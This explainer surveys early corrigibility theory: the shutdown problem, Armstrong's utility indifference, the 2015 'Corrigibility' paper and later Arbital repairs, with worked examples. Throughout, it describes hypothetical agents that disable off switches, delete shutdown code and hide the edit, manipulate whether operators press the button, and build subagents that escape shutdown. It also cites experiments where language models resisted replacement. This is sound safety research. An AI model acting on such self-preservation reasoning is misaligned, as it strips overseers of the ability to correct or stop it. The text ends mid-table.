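# Arbital's shutdown problem and utility indifference pages, and early theory of AI corrigibility

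## Why an AI might resist its off switch, and Armstrong's 2010 proposal

The shutdown problem in AI safety theory is how to design a useful AI agent that shuts down when its operators press a button, without trying to prevent or cause the press. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps its makers' attempts to correct it or shut it down, and the off switch is the simplest case. People have hoped since at least 1951 that such a switch would keep them safe. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a radio address from that year in which Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments".

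Much of the early technical work came from two small institutes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry. It was originally called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and announced its current name in January 2013 (MIRI, 2013). The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005, and it closed in April 2024. Yudkowsky and others wrote up many of the ideas on Arbital, a website that its makers planned as a successor to Wikipedia. The project ended in 2017, and the team behind the forum LessWrong later moved the pages to its own site (*Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*).

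### Why almost any goal favours staying on

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and the agent's planning favours outcomes with higher numbers. An expected utility maximiser is an agent that picks the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by their probability.

Suppose a robot's only job is to fetch coffee, and its utility function assigns 10 to outcomes in which the coffee arrives and 0 to all others. Going by the corridor works 90% of the time, which gives an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Going by the stairs works 70% of the time, which gives an expected utility of 7, so the robot takes the corridor.

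If the robot has an off switch, and there is a 20% chance that someone presses it before the robot gets back, the value of setting out falls to 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. Suppose the robot could disable the switch first, and the delay would lower its chance of success from 90% to 88%. That plan is worth 8.8, so the robot disables the switch, even though its utility function contains nothing about survival. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, summarizes the point as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

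The general argument is older than the coffee robot. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would develop certain "drives", including self-protection, acquiring resources and protecting their own utility functions. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. His standard example, in the transcript he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a chess robot. The robot can't play chess once it is off, so any action that lets people turn it off scores very low by its own measure.

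Omohundro also argued that self-improving systems tend to become expected utility maximisers. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off, and a rival can exploit the pattern. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has reason to repair such flaws, and according to economic theory, the repaired system is an expected utility maximiser. The argument doesn't show that every existing program is one.

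"Almost any goal" also has exceptions. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, set aside "perverse" goals such as turning oneself off, as irrelevant to most real systems. A less exotic exception depends on the sign of the rewards. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that an idealised reward-maximising agent seeks death if its rewards are negative and avoids it if they are positive. If death counts as zero reward for ever, an agent that collects −1 an hour gains by dying. The incentive to stay on therefore depends on how the value of being off compares with the value of running, and a designer can in principle change either.

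Omohundro expected listeners to accept the argument and start designing around it. Instead, he recalled, some stood up red in the face and shouted that economics doesn't describe intelligence. The evidence has since shifted somewhat in his favour. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews experiments in which several recent language models resisted shutdown or replacement, though researchers had built the scenarios to provoke such resistance.

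### Shutdown code that the agent can delete

An obvious remedy is to add a function to the software that suspends the program to disk when someone presses the button, whatever the agent's plans. This works as long as the agent can't edit its own code. Arbital's *Utility indifference* page explains what goes wrong if it can.

Suppose an agent's code searches for plans that produce paperclips. The agent predicts that it will make 1,000 paperclips over the next year if it keeps running and 300 if someone presses the shutdown button, which it thinks has a 10% chance of happening. It can expect 930 paperclips if it keeps the shutdown function and nearly 1,000 if it deletes it. The same search that compares ways of bending wire also finds this deletion, because editing the code is another action with predictable effects on paperclips. The agent may also find it useful to hide the edit from its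 programmers.

This design lacks reflective consistency. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would not rewrite its own code or goals given the chance. The paperclip code was reflectively consistent before the programmers added the shutdown function. Afterwards the AI still pursued paperclips, but its code was no longer the best for producing them, so the AI had a reason to rewrite that code.

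Omohundro considered two further barriers, blocking the program's access to its own machine code and giving it a revulsion against changing itself. He expected a capable system to look for ways around either, for instance by building a second program to do the computations it could not do itself. However, an agent that maximises a utility function normally has reason to protect that function, because a successor with different goals would serve its present goals badly. If designers could build the willingness to be shut down into the utility function, the agent would have a reason to keep it.

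Suppose the coffee robot's utility function gives a fixed value to outcomes in which someone has switched it off. The right value is hard to choose. If it is too low, say 5, the robot does better by disabling the switch. If it is too high, say 12, the robot does better by pressing the switch itself. To remove both incentives, the value must exactly equal the utility the robot expects from staying on, which changes whenever its prospects change.

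### The detonator and the chance event

Stuart Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), a five-page technical report for FHI, proposed a way to strike that balance automatically. The Arbital page calls it the first proposal for solving the shutdown problem. Armstrong's scenario uses explosives instead of an off switch. An AI pursues motives that its makers don't fully understand, and a person keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to blow it up at the first sign that it is turning against people. An AI that expects this will plan to seize the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong wanted to make the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off, without changing anything else about it.

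Armstrong's earlier LessWrong post, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, gives a small example in which an AI wants to take control and an observer can set off explosives that would destroy it. If the AI neutralises the observer first, its plan has a 2% chance of failing because it is more complicated. If it ignores the observer, the chance of failing for ordinary reasons is 1%, but the explosives have a 99% chance of firing. If control has a utility of 100 and both failure and destruction have a utility of 0, neutralising the observer is worth 98 and ignoring the observer about 1. If the utility of destruction is raised to 100 as well, ignoring the observer is worth 99, so the AI leaves the detonator alone. The observer then destroys it about 98 times in 100.

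That fix requires the designers to know which outcomes count as a takeover and how much utility each one has. Armstrong pointed out that if they knew that, they would just give takeover a utility of zero or minus infinity. He needed an adjustment that works without anyone understanding the utility function, so he tied the explosives to a chance event.

The event, X, could be a quantum measurement that the detonator sets off, with outcome 1 or 0. The explosives fire if X = 1, and the designers choose the apparatus to make X = 1 very likely. The requirement "be indifferent to destruction" then becomes "be indifferent to whether X is 1 or 0", which has an exact mathematical form.

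Armstrong starts from the set of all possible worlds, where a world is a complete history, future included. He sorts the worlds in which X happens into groups, putting two worlds in the same group if they have the same history up to X. Within a group E, the worlds differ only in how X comes out and in what follows. E1 is the part of the group where X = 1, and E0 the part where X = 0. U(E1) and U(E0) are the probability-weighted average utilities of the two parts under the AI's original utility function u. The new utility function v is:

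- v = u in worlds where X never happens, and in worlds where X = 0;
- v = u − U(E1) + U(E0) in worlds where X = 1.

Suppose that in one group the X = 0 worlds average 10, while the X = 1 worlds are worth 0 or 4 with equal chance. Then U(E1) = 2 and U(E0) = 10, so the correction adds 8 to every X = 1 world. Those worlds are now worth 8 or 12, and their average is 10. They still differ by 4 because the correction is the same for both, so the agent ranks what might follow X = 1 as it did before.

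Replacing u with v removes the agent's reason to change p, the probability that X = 1. Under u, the expected utility of the group is 2p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 8p. This is 2.8 when p is 0.9 and 9.2 when p is 0.1, so an agent with utility function u would give up as much as 6.4 units of utility to lower p from 0.9 to 0.1. Under v, the expected utility is 10p + 10(1 − p), which is 10 for every p. The agent therefore gains nothing by tampering with p, and if tampering takes any effort, the agent does better without it.

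### Why the groups must share a history

Armstrong first tried a simpler method, a single correction that made the average utility of all X = 1 worlds equal to that of all X = 0 worlds. Bostrom found the flaw, which shows up in an example with four equally likely worlds, two with X = 0 and utilities 2 and 0, and two with X = 1 and utilities 0 and 0. The averages are 1 and 0, so the correction raises both X = 1 worlds to 1. Then, before X happens, the AI learns a fact that rules out the X = 0 world worth 0 and one of the X = 1 worlds. The remaining X = 0 world is worth 2 and the remaining X = 1 world is worth 1, so the AI again has a reason to prevent the explosion.

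Grouping worlds by their history solves this problem. Worlds in the same group are identical until X, so anything the AI learns before X rules out either the whole group or none of it. Armstrong's theorem follows from this. It states that until X happens, an agent that maximises v makes the same decisions whatever the value of p.

A commenter on the LessWrong post tested the idea with a lottery ticket that wins 99 with a 1% chance and otherwise loses 1, so it is worth 0 on average. Suppose the agent buys the ticket and arranges to die if it loses, so that it survives only in worlds where it has won. The commenter argued that if indifference gives death the same utility as survival, death is also worth 99, and the plan looks excellent. Armstrong replied that the draw comes before X, so worlds where the ticket has lost form their own groups. In those groups, the correction gives dying the same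 utility as surviving, which is −1. The plan is therefore worth 0, the same as the ticket alone. The commenter accepted this and traced part of the confusion to the post's wording. The post grouped worlds by what the AI could observe, so an agent that shut its eyes before the draw would have kept winning and losing worlds in the same group, whereas the report groups worlds by what has actually happened.

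### What the adjusted agent would do

In later comments on LessWrong, under *Utility Indifference (2010) by FHI researcher*, Armstrong wrote that the agent behaves as if it believed the detonator could never work, although it doesn't believe this. Designers could get the same behaviour by making the agent certain that X will be 0. Armstrong thought this was worse, because if X turned out to be 1 and the agent survived, it would have seen something it considered impossible.

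Because the agent acts as if the detonator were a dud, the explosives no longer deter it from misbehaving. For anyone who also wants a deterrent, Armstrong suggested a second set of explosives to which the agent is not indifferent. The agent might also take charge of an unstable nuclear reactor without planning for its own sudden end, which would make the button too dangerous to press. Armstrong agreed, and called the scheme "nothing like a complete solution". Another commenter observed that the agent would still have reason to avoid every other means of stopping it, and so would behave well until it could defeat them all. Armstrong replied only that the agent might deal with the other safeguards first, which would give people time. Since v contains no instruction to shut down, only the explosives stop the agent, whereas in the 2015 version of indifference the button changes the agent's goal.

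The report itself names further limits. X should be something like a quantum measurement, so that p stays constant and the agent can't learn the result early. If the agent became certain before the event that X would not be 0, U(E0) would be an average over impossible worlds, which is zero divided by zero and so undefined. People are also unlikely to be able to sort all possible worlds into the right groups. The AI would be better at it, but giving it the job is risky because the safeguard depends on the groups.

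Armstrong worried most about self-improvement. He treated the adjustment as a filter that turns u into v, and noted that applying it again leaves v unchanged because the averages already match. He expected an agent with a filtered utility function to choose another filtered one when it rewrote itself, but he had no proof and described exceptions. Someone might threaten to destroy every AI that had the filter, which would give the agent a reason to drop it. Or the agent might keep the filter but raise the utility of defecting in worlds where X never happens, which the correction does not affect.

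## The 2015 "Corrigibility" paper, and where utility indifference fails

Armstrong's 2010 scheme gave the agent no instruction to shut down. He later joined three MIRI researchers, Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky, to write "Corrigibility", which added such an instruction and examined whether indifference would still work. MIRI announced the paper in *New paper* on 18 October 2014, and Soares presented it at a workshop in Austin, Texas, in January 2015.

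In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) said that a corrigible agent should tolerate an off switch and should not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and stay correctable as it rewrites itself or builds other agents.

### Penalties and uncertain goals

One obvious safeguard is to subtract utility for deceiving the programmers, blocking the button or building agents that have no button. But an agent whose utility function differs from the one its programmers intended still gains if they think they got it right, because then they leave the function alone. Under a penalty for deception, it therefore has a reason to look for ways of influencing them that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues argued that nobody should build a system that looks for ways to harm them,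 even if they expect the search to fail. They compared the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

Another proposal is to leave the agent unsure of its goal, so that it has a reason to learn from people. For example, programmers might tell an agent to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, expecting to steer it by voicing their own dissatisfaction. The agent would study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. It can learn facts relevant to the rule the programmers gave it for working out what is right, but it has no reason to let them correct a mistake in that rule.

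Russell and LaVictoire soon revived the idea in *Corrigibility in AI systems*, a grant proposal with milestones for 2016. They suggested that an agent unsure of what its operator wants could treat a press of the button as evidence that its utility function is wrong, and they planned to prove either that such an agent is corrigible or that it can't be. Their suggestion doesn't answer the drugging example, because an agent could defer to the button for the reason they gave and still resist changes to its rule for interpreting a press.

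### Three steps and five requirements

The model in the 2015 paper has three steps. The agent takes an action, a1. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which, perhaps along with other facts. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a2, which may be to shut down. The agent knows how likely each observation is after each possible a1, and it chooses a1 by working out what it would do next after each observation.

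The programmers supply two utility functions. The normal utility function, U_N, is their first attempt at writing down what they want, and it may be wrong. The shutdown utility function, U_S, favours shutting down safely. The task is to combine them into a single function U that meets five requirements, which the authors called desiderata:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
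2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

A subagent here is any program or machine that the agent creates to do part of its work. Nayebi (2026) still uses a paraphrase of the list as a definition of corrigibility.

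### Why simply joining the two functions fails

The simplest combination scores an outcome by U_N if nobody presses the button and by U_S if somebody does. This meets the first requirement as long as U_S ranks shutting down above carrying on. Adding a constant to U_S alone changes no choices, so it describes the same goal whether a shutdown scores 4 or 20. But the constant becomes a problem when U_S is combined with U_N, because the agent then weighs scores from one against scores from the other.

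Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 50%. The agent can give up 1 unit of U_N to lower that chance to 10%, for instance by misleading the programmers, or give up 1 unit to raise it to 90%. Its expected utility is then:

| Plan | Shutdown worth 4 | Shutdown worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing special | 7 | 15 |
| Pay 1 to cut the chance of a press to 10% | 8.5 | 10.1 |
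| Pay 1 to raise the chance of a press to 90% | 4.5 | 18.9 |

The 8.5, for example, is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4. As with the coffee robot, the agent gives something up to avoid shutdown if shutdown's value is too low, and to bring it about if that value is too high.

Theorem 1 covers any action that makes a press less likely but reduces U_N. The agent prefers such an action to leaving the button alone if shutdown is worth less than some threshold, which depends on the action. Theorem 2 shows that the agent prefers an action that makes a press more likely if shutdown is worth more than some threshold. In the example the thresholds are 7.75 and 10.25. Between them the agent leaves the button alone, but only because manipulating it would reduce U_N by 1. If the loss were 0.1, the safe range would run from 9.775 to 10.025, and as the loss approaches zero, the range shrinks to the single value 10.

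An agent can make a press of the shutdown button less likely without manipulating its programmers. For example, if it takes extra trouble to make a subagent correctable, the programmers may be reassured and have less reason to press the button. Soares and colleagues worried more about an agent that makes a press more likely. If shutdown is worth too much to the agent and it can't press the button itself, it might do deliberate harm so that the programmers press it.

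### The correcting term

Since the right value changes with the agent's prospects, Soares and colleagues adapted Armstrong's method and let the agent's own expectations set it:

- U = U_N if nobody presses the button;
- U = U_S + f(a1) if somebody does.

For the agent to be indifferent, the two cases must have the same expected utility after any first action:

E[U_N | no press; a1] = E[U_S | press; a1] + f(a1)

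The left-hand side is the average of U_N over the outcomes in which nobody presses the button, weighted by their probability, if the agent takes action a1. Rearranging gives the correcting term:

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1]

The first part adds what the agent would have gained by staying on, and the second subtracts what it expects to gain from shutdown. If normal operation is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 4, then f is 6 and a press counts as 10. If shutdown is worth 20, f is −10 and a press still counts as 10. If the agent loses 1 by changing the chance of a press, the normal case falls to 9, and the correction brings the press case to 9 as well. The agent therefore gets 9 whether it makes a press more likely or less likely, compared with 10 if it does neither.

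The term f can't change which option is best at the agent's last step. It depends only on a1, which is in the past by then, so it adds the same amount to every remaining option. The definition of f is therefore not circular, even though its expectations depend on what the agent will do at the last step, which depends on U, which contains f. An agent that acted many times would need a separate correction for every partial history.

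Theorem 3 follows immediately. After a press, the agent chooses exactly as an agent with U_S alone would, which meets the first requirement. Theorem 4 concerns the choice of a1. Both the press and no-press cases have the value E[U_N | no press; a1], so the probability of a press drops out of the calculation, as p did in Armstrong's 2010 version. The agent picks the action that maximizes E[U_N | no press; a1] and won't give up any of it to make a press more or less likely.

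Theorem 5 describes the resulting behaviour. Until it observes the button, the agent acts exactly like an agent that has only U_N and believes nobody will press the button. If nobody does, it continues to maximise U_N. On one reading, this behaviour satisfies the fifth requirement, but it is also where the problems with utility indifference begin.

### An agent that pays nothing to stay correctable

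Suppose the agent is beginning a construction project and must write the software that controls the heavy machinery. It could make the machines halt safely when someone presses the button, but that would take a little extra programming. Say the quick version of the software is worth 10 under U_N and the careful version 9.99. After a press, U_S assigns 4 if the machines halt and −1,000 if they don't.

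The correcting term cancels this difference. For the quick version, f is 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, so a press counts as −1,000 + 1,010 = 10. For the careful version, f is 5.99 and a press counts as 9.99, so the agent writes the quick version. Changing the −1,000 to minus a million wouldn't help, because f would grow by the same amount. Theorem 6 generalises the example by showing that the agent accepts any loss in U_S for any gain in U_N.

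The agent in this example still shuts itself down on command, but the machines keep going. Russell and LaVictoire described a similar case in which an automated scientist, spread over several computers, stops when its operators tell it to but leaves uncontrolled subagents running the laboratories. The same reasoning applies when an agent acquires hardware, starts new processes or rewrites its own code.

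Soares and colleagues thought this failure would be hard to repair, because the compensation that causes it also makes the agent indifferent. They also saw a conflict between their own requirements. An agent that maximised only U_N would take the extra 0.01, so an agent that preserves its shutdown behaviour must sometimes depart from U_N. Designers would need to decide how much U_N it should give up. An agent that preserved its shutdown behaviour no matter how much U_N it lost would not be safe, since it might spend huge resources repeatedly verifying that it could still shut down.

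### Managing the news

Theorem 4 ensures that the agent gains nothing merely by changing how often people press the button, but the agent can still gain by changing the circumstances in which they press it.

Suppose U_N assigns 10 to a fair coin landing heads and 0 to it landing tails. If the agent only watches, the coin has no connection with the button, and the agent's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. But the agent could instead build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press; a1] is 10. The correcting term gives the tails case the same value. The arm therefore raises the agent's expected utility from 5 to 10 without changing the coin's odds.

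The trick works on any gamble. The lottery ticket discussed under Armstrong's 2010 proposal was worth 0 on average. Under the 2015 formula, it is worth the full prize of 99 if the agent also builds an arm that presses the button whenever the ticket loses. Yudkowsky called such a device an "infinite improbability drive". An agent with one will take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

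Soares and colleagues compared this with evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. In 1981 the philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory as "an irrational policy of managing the news". The arm makes an unpressed button a sign of heads without affecting the coin, but the agent acts as if the arm had made heads more likely.

The agent can also have an incentive to prevent the button from being pressed. If an arm already presses the button on heads, removing it raises the agent's expected utility from 0 to 5. In a realistic setting, the programmers might take the place of the arm. If they tend to shut the agent down when it receives what it considers very good news, it has an incentive to change them. An agent that can't reach its button might also commit itself to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that people press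 the button. "Corrigibility" suggests that replacing conditional reasoning with counterfactual reasoning might fix this, but leaves the idea for later work.

The physicist Max Tegmark asked Fallenstein whether every way of combining U_N and U_S, however complicated, would have such consequences. Fallenstein replied that it depends on what "maximise U_N until the press" means. If it means choosing the a1 with the highest E[U_N | no press; a1], that already determines the agent's first action, so any function that satisfies it will lead the agent to build the same arm. If it means something else, someone has to say what, and which meaning is right can't be settled by a theorem.

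### Does Armstrong's own version escape?

Armstrong was one of the paper's four authors, but its formula differs slightly from his own. He pointed this out to Fallenstein, who had acknowledged the difference by March 2015.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, written for the same workshop, kept the chance event from his 2010 report. A command to change goals passes through a random process that almost always lets it through and very rarely blocks it for good. If the command gets through, the agent's utility function changes from U_N to the following, apart from a constant left over from earlier changes:

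U_S − E[U_S | command gets through] + E[U_N | command blocked]

This compares a command that gets through with a command that fails, whereas f compares a press with no press. In the coin example, if the arm presses the button on tails and the process blocks the command, the agent still has tails, which is worth 0. Building the arm is therefore worth 5, the same as watching.

Readers have since confused the two versions. Under Armstrong's later post *Double indifference is better indifference*, a commenter imagined a subagent that receives between 1 and 10 units of resources, can make that many paperclips, and presses the button if it receives 5 or fewer. The commenter calculated that this plan is worth 8, the average of the higher amounts, while just making paperclips is worth 5.5. Armstrong replied that the low amounts keep their own average of 3, because the comparison is with what would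 happen if the command failed and the subagent had received the same amount. The plan is therefore worth (3 + 8) / 2 = 5.5, so pressing the button gains nothing.

At the end of their discussion of the heavy machinery, Soares and colleagues credited Armstrong's version with a different advantage. They wrote that it averts "this particular failure mode" but still leads agents to act as if they had incorrect beliefs, and so to take bad gambles. The claim about the failure mode conflicts with Armstrong's own account. He accepted that his agent might not preserve the machinery for updating its values, might build subagents without it, and would sacrifice anything it may value in future for a tiny gain now. He called this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", though possibly an undesirable one, and thought a small tweak might resolve some of the difficulties. The arithmetic supports his account,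 because his formula subtracts the expected value of U_S just as f does, so the agent still prefers 10 to 9.99. His version does avert managing the news, and the remark about "this particular failure mode" probably belongs in the discussion of that failure.

The complaint about bad gambles is justified. Fallenstein's example is an agent that arranges for someone to press its button and then bets on whether the command gets through. It offers a businessperson everything it owns if the command gets through, in return for ten times as much if the command is blocked. The agent plans as though a blockage were certain, so the bet looks excellent to it. If the real chance of a blockage is one in 10^100, the businessperson gladly accepts and the agent loses everything. In the exchange under *Double indifference is better indifference*, Armstrong conceded that his agent would bet at any odds against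 its goals ever changing. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* generalises the complaint by proving that an agent can't robustly satisfy even a weak condition of indifference to an event such as its shutdown while also choosing sanely between bets that don't affect the probability of that event.

Armstrong's version also needs a chance event that the agent can't influence. Otherwise the agent could make sure someone presses the button and rig the process to block the command only if it wins the lottery, which brings back the improbability drive. In *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015), Armstrong suggested using a chaotic process, or the recorded but still unrevealed result of a past process. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that the agent's plans would then depend heavily on what people do in an extremely improbable case. If a button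 that works 99.999999% of the time failed, they would probably panic and turn the machine off anyway.

### The verdict in 2015

Soares and colleagues concluded that the shutdown problem was unsolved, and that perhaps no simple combination of U_N and U_S with a correcting term could meet all five requirements. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* likewise described Armstrong's technique as only a partial solution. Further progress might mean giving up utility maximisation, although the authors had no alternative to propose.

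"Corrigibility" also sets aside a hard part of the problem by taking U_S as given. An agent that runs on one computer and has barely affected the outside world can suspend itself to disk and turn off the power. But if an agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping the machinery at once could endanger people nearby, while taking the building down first would keep parts of the agent running for hours or days.

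"Corrigibility" describes the shutdown button as a toy model for studying how to remove the incentives that intelligent agents would otherwise have to deceive and manipulate their programmers. The paper does not anticipate that anyone will attach such a button to a real machine, and it says the eventual theory of corrigibility will quite likely look nothing like a combination of two utility functions.

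## The Arbital pages, from 2016: further repairs and why they fail

Arbital's pages on shutdown mostly came after the paper "Corrigibility" and drew on it. Yudkowsky dated his page *Shutdown problem* 28 March 2016 and last updated it in February 2017. The longer *Utility indifference* page has no date, but it links to the paper as an introduction and describes a proposal that readers were discussing by April 2016. An early draft of the page ends after the first failed repair with the words "in progress", so the later repairs were added afterwards. The parent page on corrigibility may be older, since Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* dates it to 2015.

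Some of the repairs predate the pages that describe them. When Soares announced the paper on LessWrong in *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)* (2014), readers proposed fixes in the comments.

### Writing a goal of switching off

The shutdown page divides the problem into two tasks. The first is to write U_S, the shutdown utility function, which the 2015 paper took as given. The second, which the *Utility indifference* page calls the switch problem, is to combine U_S with U_N.

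The first task is harder than it looks. Suppose U_S is 1 if the AI stays off permanently and 0 otherwise. If the AI just powers down, there may be a 0.1% chance that somebody turns it on again. It can reduce that chance by first building a machine to guard it, and the machine can reduce it further by acquiring more resources. Yudkowsky therefore asked for a function that the AI can satisfy without leaving behind a hidden copy of itself. Such a copy might pursue the old goal and take over all the matter in the universe to keep the original off.

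Arbital's *Shutdown utility function* adds further conditions. Inactivity alone proves little, since a rock also does nothing harmful, so the function must switch off a generally intelligent agent that would make paperclips if it had a paperclip utility function instead. The function must also be safe for an agent that could bring about any outcome directly. Giving all outcomes equal utility doesn't work, because the agent then has no reason to prefer one action to another, and its internal systems might keep running anyway and do harm. One reader suggested a goal that the AI meets once the chance of running its power-off routine exceeds 99.999%. The AI would then have no reason to pursue the last fraction of a per cent, but the reader conceded that it might copy itself before powering off.

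An abort function would be more useful still. The agent would wind down its plans with few side effects and save itself to disk with its log files intact, which is roughly what the 2015 paper's example of a half-finished building requires. Arbital recommends solving the simpler version first.

Arbital's *Shutdown problem* also lists a harder version of the problem, in which the AI wants its switch to exist and repairs it if it is damaged. Soares and colleagues had included repairing safety measures in their account of corrigibility. Arbital's *Corrigibility* page leaves such repair out of the basic specification, because people may prefer an AI that is passive about its own shutdown to one that actively helps.

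### The switch as a simple case of value learning

An AI that learns what people want must let its goal depend on what it observes. Suppose a household robot asks its owner whether to clean the kitchen or the garden. Its utility function counts a clean kitchen if the owner says "kitchen" and a clean garden if the owner says "garden". If the robot expects utility 10 from cleaning the kitchen and 6 from cleaning the garden, it gains by asking a leading question or by rewriting its code so that every answer counts as "kitchen".

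The switch problem has the same structure, but with only one yes-or-no observation, the button. The agent must want to keep the mechanism that changes its goal, even if it can edit its own code, and it must not try to influence whether the button is pressed. A method that fails here has little chance of working with the complicated observations from which an AI would learn human values. The *Utility indifference* page also expresses the hope that removing the incentive to avoid shutdown would show how to remove other dangerous incentives.

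### Recalculating the correcting term

The first repair on the page adds a correcting term, θ, to U_S:

θ = max E[U_N | a] − max E[U_S | a]

Each maximum is the highest expected utility that any available action a can achieve. The page inaccurately credits this formula to Armstrong's 2010 report, which has no shutdown utility function.

A problem arises when the agent makes a series of decisions and recalculates θ at each one. Suppose that in the morning the agent expects 10 from normal operation and 4 from shutdown, so θ is 6. At noon a machine breaks, the best it can get from U_N falls to 7, and the new θ is 3. The agent is indifferent at noon, because a press is worth 4 + 3 = 7, the same as carrying on. But under the morning's θ, a press at noon is worth 4 + 6 = 10, while carrying on is still worth 7. In the morning, the agent would therefore want its later self to seek a press after a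 breakdown, so it has a reason to rewrite its code to keep θ at 6.

The designers could instead write the recalculation into the utility function, so that the morning agent already uses whatever θ will apply at noon. The agent then agrees with its later self but stops caring about U_S, because θ makes up for any loss. It can therefore delete its shutdown function without losing utility. Theorem 6 of the 2015 paper describes the same failure. The argument is Yudkowsky and Fallenstein's, and the page adds a rule of thumb: "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

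### Fixed weights

A different repair drops the correcting term and gives the two functions fixed weights. Before a press, the agent scores each action a by:

0.75 × E[U_N | a, no press] + 0.25 × E[U_S | a, press]

The weights don't depend on the actual probability of a press, so the agent gains nothing merely by changing that probability. U_S also has a positive sign, which gives the agent a reason to keep its shutdown machinery working. In the construction example, the quick software scores 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−1,000) = −242.5 and the careful software scores about 8.5, so the agent now writes the careful version.

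The choice of weights is somewhat arbitrary. In the 2014 comments, Soares observed that changing them has the same effect as rescaling U_S relative to U_N. Another commenter, lackofcheese, worried about an AI that decides it must take over the world to save it. Such an AI might leave the shutdown mechanism out of its subagents because so much U_N is at stake, but scaling up U_S enough to prevent this would make U_S dominate small decisions. lackofcheese thought a U_S with larger penalties for larger failures could solve this.

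Managing the news is a more serious problem. Suppose the agent buys the earlier lottery ticket, with its 1% chance of winning 99, and commits to pressing the button if the ticket loses. The first part of the score is then 0.75 × 99 = 74.25, compared with 0 if the agent doesn't play. The agent acts as if its commitment gave the ticket a 75% chance of winning. But the ticket still loses 99 times in 100, and each time the agent shuts itself down. Fixed weights reduce the error without removing it, since under the 2015 formula the agent acted as if a win were certain.

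Armstrong's *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* (2016) proposes basing the probability of a button press on background evidence instead of fixing it by hand. Three years later, a commenter pointed out that the lottery trick still works, because the agent's commitment to press the button after a loss doesn't change the probability based on that evidence.

### Looking for a stable action

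The AI researchers Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered using the true probability of a press to set the weights. The agent looks for an action and a probability q such that the action is best when the weights are 1 − q and q, and q is the true probability of a press if the agent takes that action.

The *Utility indifference* page first tries a simplified version of this rule, which still uses ordinary conditional expectations. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, and the agent can commit to pressing the button either if it hits or if it misses. The agent starts by assuming a 10% chance of a press:

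| Assumed chance of a press | Commitment that looks best | Apparent chance of a hit | Real chance of a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Press if it hits | 10% | 99% |
| 99% | Press if it misses | 1% | 1% |
| 1% | Press if it hits | 1% | 99% |

In the first row, tying the press to a hit makes a hit look only as likely as a press. But the asteroid really has a 99% chance of hitting, so this commitment makes the real chance of a press 99%. Once the assumed chance is updated to 99%, tying the press to a miss looks better, which lowers the real chance to 1%. The first commitment then looks best again, so the assumed chance alternates between 1% and 99% forever.

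The cycle depends on an unstated assumption that a hit is about as bad under U_S as under U_N. If U_S ignores asteroids, pressing the button after a hit looks best at every value of q, and the agent can settle on that policy with q at 99%. This policy is stable but no safer, because the agent still acts as if the button could deflect the asteroid.

### Cutting the button off from its causes

The full proposal uses the causal counterfactual do(), a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. do(press) means that something outside the situation sets the button to "pressed", regardless of what would normally cause or prevent a press. Setting the button this way gives no evidence about the asteroid, which has a 99% chance of hitting in both cases, so a commitment to press after a hit no longer looks useful.

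Soares had described a similar repair in the 2014 discussion, building on suggestions from readers. If nobody presses the button, his agent receives U_N plus the U_S it would expect under do(press). If somebody presses it, the agent receives U_S plus the U_N it would expect under do(no press). Soares thought this seemed to meet all the requirements in the paper, and said MIRI had already found something like it.

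Armstrong found a way to exploit it. Suppose people are certain to press the button, and a stranger asks the agent for 1 unit of U_N, promising 2 in return if the agent's input records no press. The agent would actually lose 1, but under do(no press) the input changes and the agent gains 1, so it accepts. Soares agreed that the agent was open to such offers. The agent would refuse if the payment depended on what people physically did, because changing the recorded input doesn't change their actions.

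In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, Olah and Taylor combined do() with the search for a stable action. They illustrated the rule with a game in which people press the button if the agent makes 10 paperclips. The game has four actions:

| Action | What happens to the button | Score under do(no press) | Score under do(press) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Nobody presses it | 0 | 10 |
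| Press the button, then shut down | The agent presses it | 0 | 5 |
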